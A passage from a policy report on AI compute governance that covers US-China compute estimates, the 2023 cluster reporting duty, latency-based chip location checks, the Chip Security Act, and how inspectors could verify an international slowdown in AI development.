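| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The range from 3 to 17 looks very wide, partly because ratios exaggerate changes in a small number. If the United States has 100 units of computing, Chinese companies have about 6 in the case with the largest US lead, 20 in both middle cases and 33 in the case with the smallest lead. Looser policy therefore adds about 14 units to China's access whether its factories do well or badly, and successful factories add about the same under either policy.

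Rhodium Group compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. A chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents therefore appears in both totals. If 14 of China's 33 units were rented in the United States, removing them from the American total would lower the lead from 3 to about 2.6. This correction applies only to the scenario with rentals, so the table slightly understates the difference between the two policies.

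Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own chips faster. The table allows a rough test of that argument. If strict enforcement caused Chinese production to take off, and a looser policy would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. On these figures, controls would reduce the lead only if they sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between those two cases.

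The timing of the benefit depends less on Chinese factories. Strict enforcement raises the lead in 2027 from 6 to 12, while under the looser policy the lead peaks at 7 that year. Rhodium Group links the choice of policy to a dispute about AI that helps build its successors. People who expect such AI to give the front-runner a decisive advantage soon, as Anthropic and many supporters of controls do, should care most about 2027. Those who expect gradual progress, such as Jensen Huang, have more reason to care who supplies China's chips in 2030.

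The figures for 2030 are much less reliable than those for 2027. Even forecasts for 2026 greatly overestimated H200 deliveries and underestimated Huawei's output. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a mix of its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either policy.

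## Reporting duties and checks on where chips are

A government can avoid much of this guesswork by requiring owners of computing capacity to report it. The United States did so in October 2023 and dropped the requirement less than fifteen months later. Congress has since considered the narrower question of whether exported chips are where the exporter said they would be. Researchers have begun to work out what records rival governments would need if they agreed to slow AI development.

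### The reporting duty of October 2023

President Biden created the reporting duty in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the Federal Register published on 1 November. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quotes the order's thresholds for models and clusters, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The owner of a cluster had to report its location and total computing power if it could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. This applied only to clusters in a single data centre whose machines were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

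The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision. At 16 bits an H100 does 989.4 trillion operations per second, so the cluster threshold is:

10²⁰ / (9.894 × 10¹⁴) = about 101,000 H100s

At 8 bits it is half that. With newer chips, the possible readings are even further apart:

| Precision | H100s at the threshold | B300s at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 101,000 | 40,000 |
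| 8 bits | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 4 bits | Not supported | 6,700 |

The owner of 30,000 B300s could therefore have argued that the cluster was below the threshold, while an official argued that it was well above.

Hardly any cluster came close to the threshold speed in 2023. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, reached about a seventh of it at 16-bit precision. By March 2025 Colossus had twice the threshold speed, and by November 2026 the five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database ranged from roughly eight to fifteen times the threshold.

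The thresholds for models and clusters also did not match. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and about 32,500 H100s would complete it in 90. A developer might therefore have had to report a model trained on a cluster that nobody had to report. The cluster threshold applied only to machines in a single data centre. At 16 bits, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have been below it at both, even if it used them together.

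### The draft rule and the order's revocation

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to the law firm Steptoe, it rested mainly on the order and on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that BIS kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send them further questions. The entry of the same name in AGORA, a database of AI laws, adds that covered companies with nothing to report would have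 to confirm this each quarter.

The draft would have filled two of the gaps in the outside estimates. It covered six months of plans, which matter because the world's AI computing nearly doubles in that time. It also covered rentals, with the company that possessed a cluster reporting the hardware and the developer reporting the training run. Officials could have compared the two reports, whereas outside analysts have to estimate how Google or Oracle divides its chips among users.

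Industry groups objected to the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised them on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. A fixed threshold does go out of date. Faster chips bring more ordinary clusters above it, as happened with the export limits of the 1990s, and better training methods let developers build an equally capable model below it. If each year's improvements cut the computing needed for a given result to a third, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Better training methods are a stronger objection to the model threshold than to the cluster threshold, because a cluster's size is of interest to a government whatever its owner trains on it.

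President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS had not finalized its draft by then.

### The duties that remain

No general federal duty to report AI clusters had replaced it by early December 2026. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI concerns models and relies on voluntary cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release. Federal agencies collect some related information, such as electricity use in the pilot surveys and chip shipments under the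 export rules, but neither gives a total for American computing.

The remaining binding thresholds apply to the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use a threshold of 10²⁶. The example from the start of the report, 10,000 H100s training for 90 days, comes to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

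A government can't work out the size of a cluster from such a report. A run of 10²⁶ operations could use 32,500 H100s for 90 days or 8,000 for a year. The thresholds also leave out clusters of any size that only run finished models.

### How response times bound a chip's distance

Export officials have a different problem, because they often know how many chips left the factory and need to know where those chips went. Satellite navigation is little help. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that an owner can fake them. The main alternative goes back to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It uses the time a message takes to travel:

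1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip, as it already does for advanced AI chips.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. A device without the key can't produce the signature.
4. The server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered:

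maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply after 6 milliseconds:

½ × 0.006 × 200,000 = 600 kilometres

The chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds.

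The test can only set a maximum distance to the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one shows very little. A reply after 30 milliseconds would allow a distance of 3,000 kilometres, which takes in southern China, but the chip might still be in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow network. Erich Grunewald, who wrote the forecast of China's chip purchases described above, is also quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* as saying that officials can only rule out that a chip is further away than the reply time allows.

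Radio links and hollow fibres carry signals faster than ordinary fibre does, at close to 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious official would use that speed to calculate the bound. In the example, the bound would grow to 900 kilometres and would still exclude China.

Accuracy depends on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a bound of 79 kilometres for a B200 in a region with many landmarks and 298 kilometres for an older chip further from a landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several landmarks and notes that chips near a border need greater accuracy. For example, Hong Kong and Shenzhen are only about 30 kilometres apart, which corresponds to a third of a millisecond.

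### What the signal can't show

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method would therefore miss diversion during shipping or storage. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would not have replied. To catch diversion during shipping, American authorities have hidden physical trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

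A chip may fail to reply to a location check for innocent reasons, either because it has broken or because its owner keeps the cluster off the internet for security. Officials would need a register of where each chip belongs in order to notice which ones had stopped replying, and someone would then have to investigate. A skilled smuggler might also extract a chip's key or take control of a landmark server.

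Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. The B200s that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use in Malaysia would pass, because they would be where their owner said they were. Location checks therefore address smuggling but not renting, which falls to rules such as the one of November 2026.

Published cost estimates differ, even though they cite the same IAPS report. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, with several dozen landmarks. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 500 H200s, so the cost of the servers is unlikely to determine whether location checks are adopted.

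CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious than the IAPS work. It calls the cost feasible but not trivial. It concludes that the checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET recommends a central system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

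### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

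Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The original bill allowed only 180 days, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. The mechanism could be software, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so the bill does not specifically require response-time checks. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. The word "periodic" allows such inspections but does not require them.

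*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article from Senator Banks's office, said the chip bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence authorisation act. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act by October. Negotiators were still discussing the chip bill in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

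The chip industry has given different answers in public and in private about whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the answer, but Nvidia's own product development supports his account. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a simple prototype for the H100, and that Nvidia is developing checks that use the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to verify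 the chip's location, starting with Blackwell chips.

Nvidia's software is optional, so an honest owner could use it to find missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Owners of older chips might be able to remove even a compulsory update, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against a return to earlier firmware is probably not secure enough. A law passed now would therefore work best on chips that Nvidia has not yet sold.

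Opponents also argue that the checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a compulsory location feature would create weaknesses that attackers could exploit. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. Still, a chip that signs a random number need not reveal its owner's data or accept outside commands.

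Location checks may pose a larger commercial risk than a technical one. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could report its location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. A compulsory American location check would give foreign buyers a better reason to worry, even if it only reported location.

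### Inspections and samples

Inspectors can check chips that don't reply, but owners can deceive inspectors too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people they meet and test that the equipment works. They also suggest video inspections in which the inspector gives unexpected instructions, so that the recording is harder to fake.

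Another of their proposals is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The arithmetic favours this method when a large share of the chips is missing:

chance of choosing at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips requested)

If half the chips are gone, five requests have a 97 per cent chance of revealing it. A 95 per cent chance takes 59 requests if 5 per cent are gone, and 299 if 1 per cent are gone. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of chips. For a country with 500,000 chips, 59 requests would be a trivial burden, but for a company with 2,000 they would cover 3 per cent of its stock. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace about 0.45 per cent of such chips a year, or nine in 2,000. That holds for occasional requests to large owners, but less so for a thorough check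 on a small one.

BIS would need help with any of this. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and modern technology, and propose that BIS-accredited private auditors do much of the work.

### Proposals to slow AI development

The same methods now have a second purpose, which is to verify a slowdown in AI development. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The programmer and blogger Willison counted 1,324 signatures soon afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the tools would have to show that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require each developer to be able to verify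 that the others had stopped.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has concentrated on checks inside companies. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work in each company with the same kind of access as employees, and called this the key step for making any commitment verifiable. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. One proposed limit is a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

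An evaluator inside a company can check such a wait without counting chips, by seeing which model the staff use. This works only if the company lets evaluators in and has no secret project elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with China but stresses that compliance would be hard to verify. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less so far. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

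### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of what verification would involve. They divide it into four tasks:

1. Confirm that companies trained and used their declared models as they said.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. Account for all the computing in known data centres.
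4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over small ones.

Counting is central to the last two. Each government would have to declare its chips, with their locations and owners, and inspectors would compare the total with production records:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips declared

The best place to start tracking chips is at production, because few factories make advanced chips. But the factories' records would also need checking. Huawei obtained wafers from TSMC through another company, so a factory's records can show the right number of chips but the wrong customer. Chips sold before an agreement would be even harder to trace, since many have passed through resellers who had no duty to keep track of them.

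At declared sites, inspectors could compare electricity use with the amount the declared chips should use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds continuous on-site monitoring and limits on the links between chips, so that a cluster could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would also rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Rerunning 1 per cent of a 10²⁶-operation training run would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so inspectors would need a substantial cluster that both sides trusted.

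These checks can expose commercial secrets. A chip count reveals something about a company's plans, and a rerun exposes its training data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on secure machines that report only whether the declaration was correct. Many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined state.

A full register would also be a list of targets for spying, sabotage and, in a war, missile strikes. The largest sites are already publicly known, so the added risk comes from listing smaller sites and details such as serial numbers and network layouts. Owners could reduce this risk by submitting an encrypted inventory that they can't later change, then decrypting only the entries that inspectors choose at random.

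### How many hidden chips would matter

The table shows what undeclared H100s could do at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Power demand is calculated with the formula from the 2025 census of AI supercomputers. Shares are relative to the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Undeclared H100s | Share of the world's stock | Work in 90 days (FLOP) | Work in a year (FLOP) | Power (megawatts) |
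|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 16 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1,600 |

If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, someone using 10,000 hidden chips could break it in about ten months, and someone using 32,500 could do so in 90 days. Present estimates are nowhere near accurate enough to rule out hidden stocks of this size. China's stock at the end of 2026 could easily be 2 million or 5 million H100e, a difference of about ninety times 32,500.

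An agreement that let both countries continue at a slower pace could tolerate larger errors. Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million H100e in November 2026. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would need more than three and a half years to do the work that Colossus 2 can do in 90 days, so it would not let a country that cheated overtake its rival quickly. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, but suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical.

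Better training methods would shrink the margin over time. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, after two years about 3,600 hidden H100s could do in 90 days what had previously taken 32,500. A treaty's limits would therefore have to fall as methods improved. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for domestic rules from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would have the government measure what the leading models can do and adjust its computing requirements accordingly. That seems better than a fixed number, though two governments would also have to agree on the test.

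Satellites could find the larger sites in the table but probably not the smaller ones. Electricity reports can cover smaller sites, because the European reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts for data centres corresponds to only about 350 H100s, but a secret site would not file a report. Electricity data are less useful for finding extra chips inside a declared site. A thousand undeclared H100s in a building the size of the original Colossus would add 0.5 per cent to its electricity use.

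A cheat could also spread the chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each would need about 0.8 megawatts per site, no more than many factories. Training across them would be slower, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained models across several campuses. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster, whereas the 2023 order counted only machines in the same data centre. Inspectors would be unlikely to find such sites one by one, so they would have to notice that some of the chips produced were unaccounted for.

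Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country, including information from sources other than inspections. For AI, Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence to the technical checks. These additions could start soonest because they need no new hardware. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were, and a site with a few hundred chips might need only a handful of people to run it.
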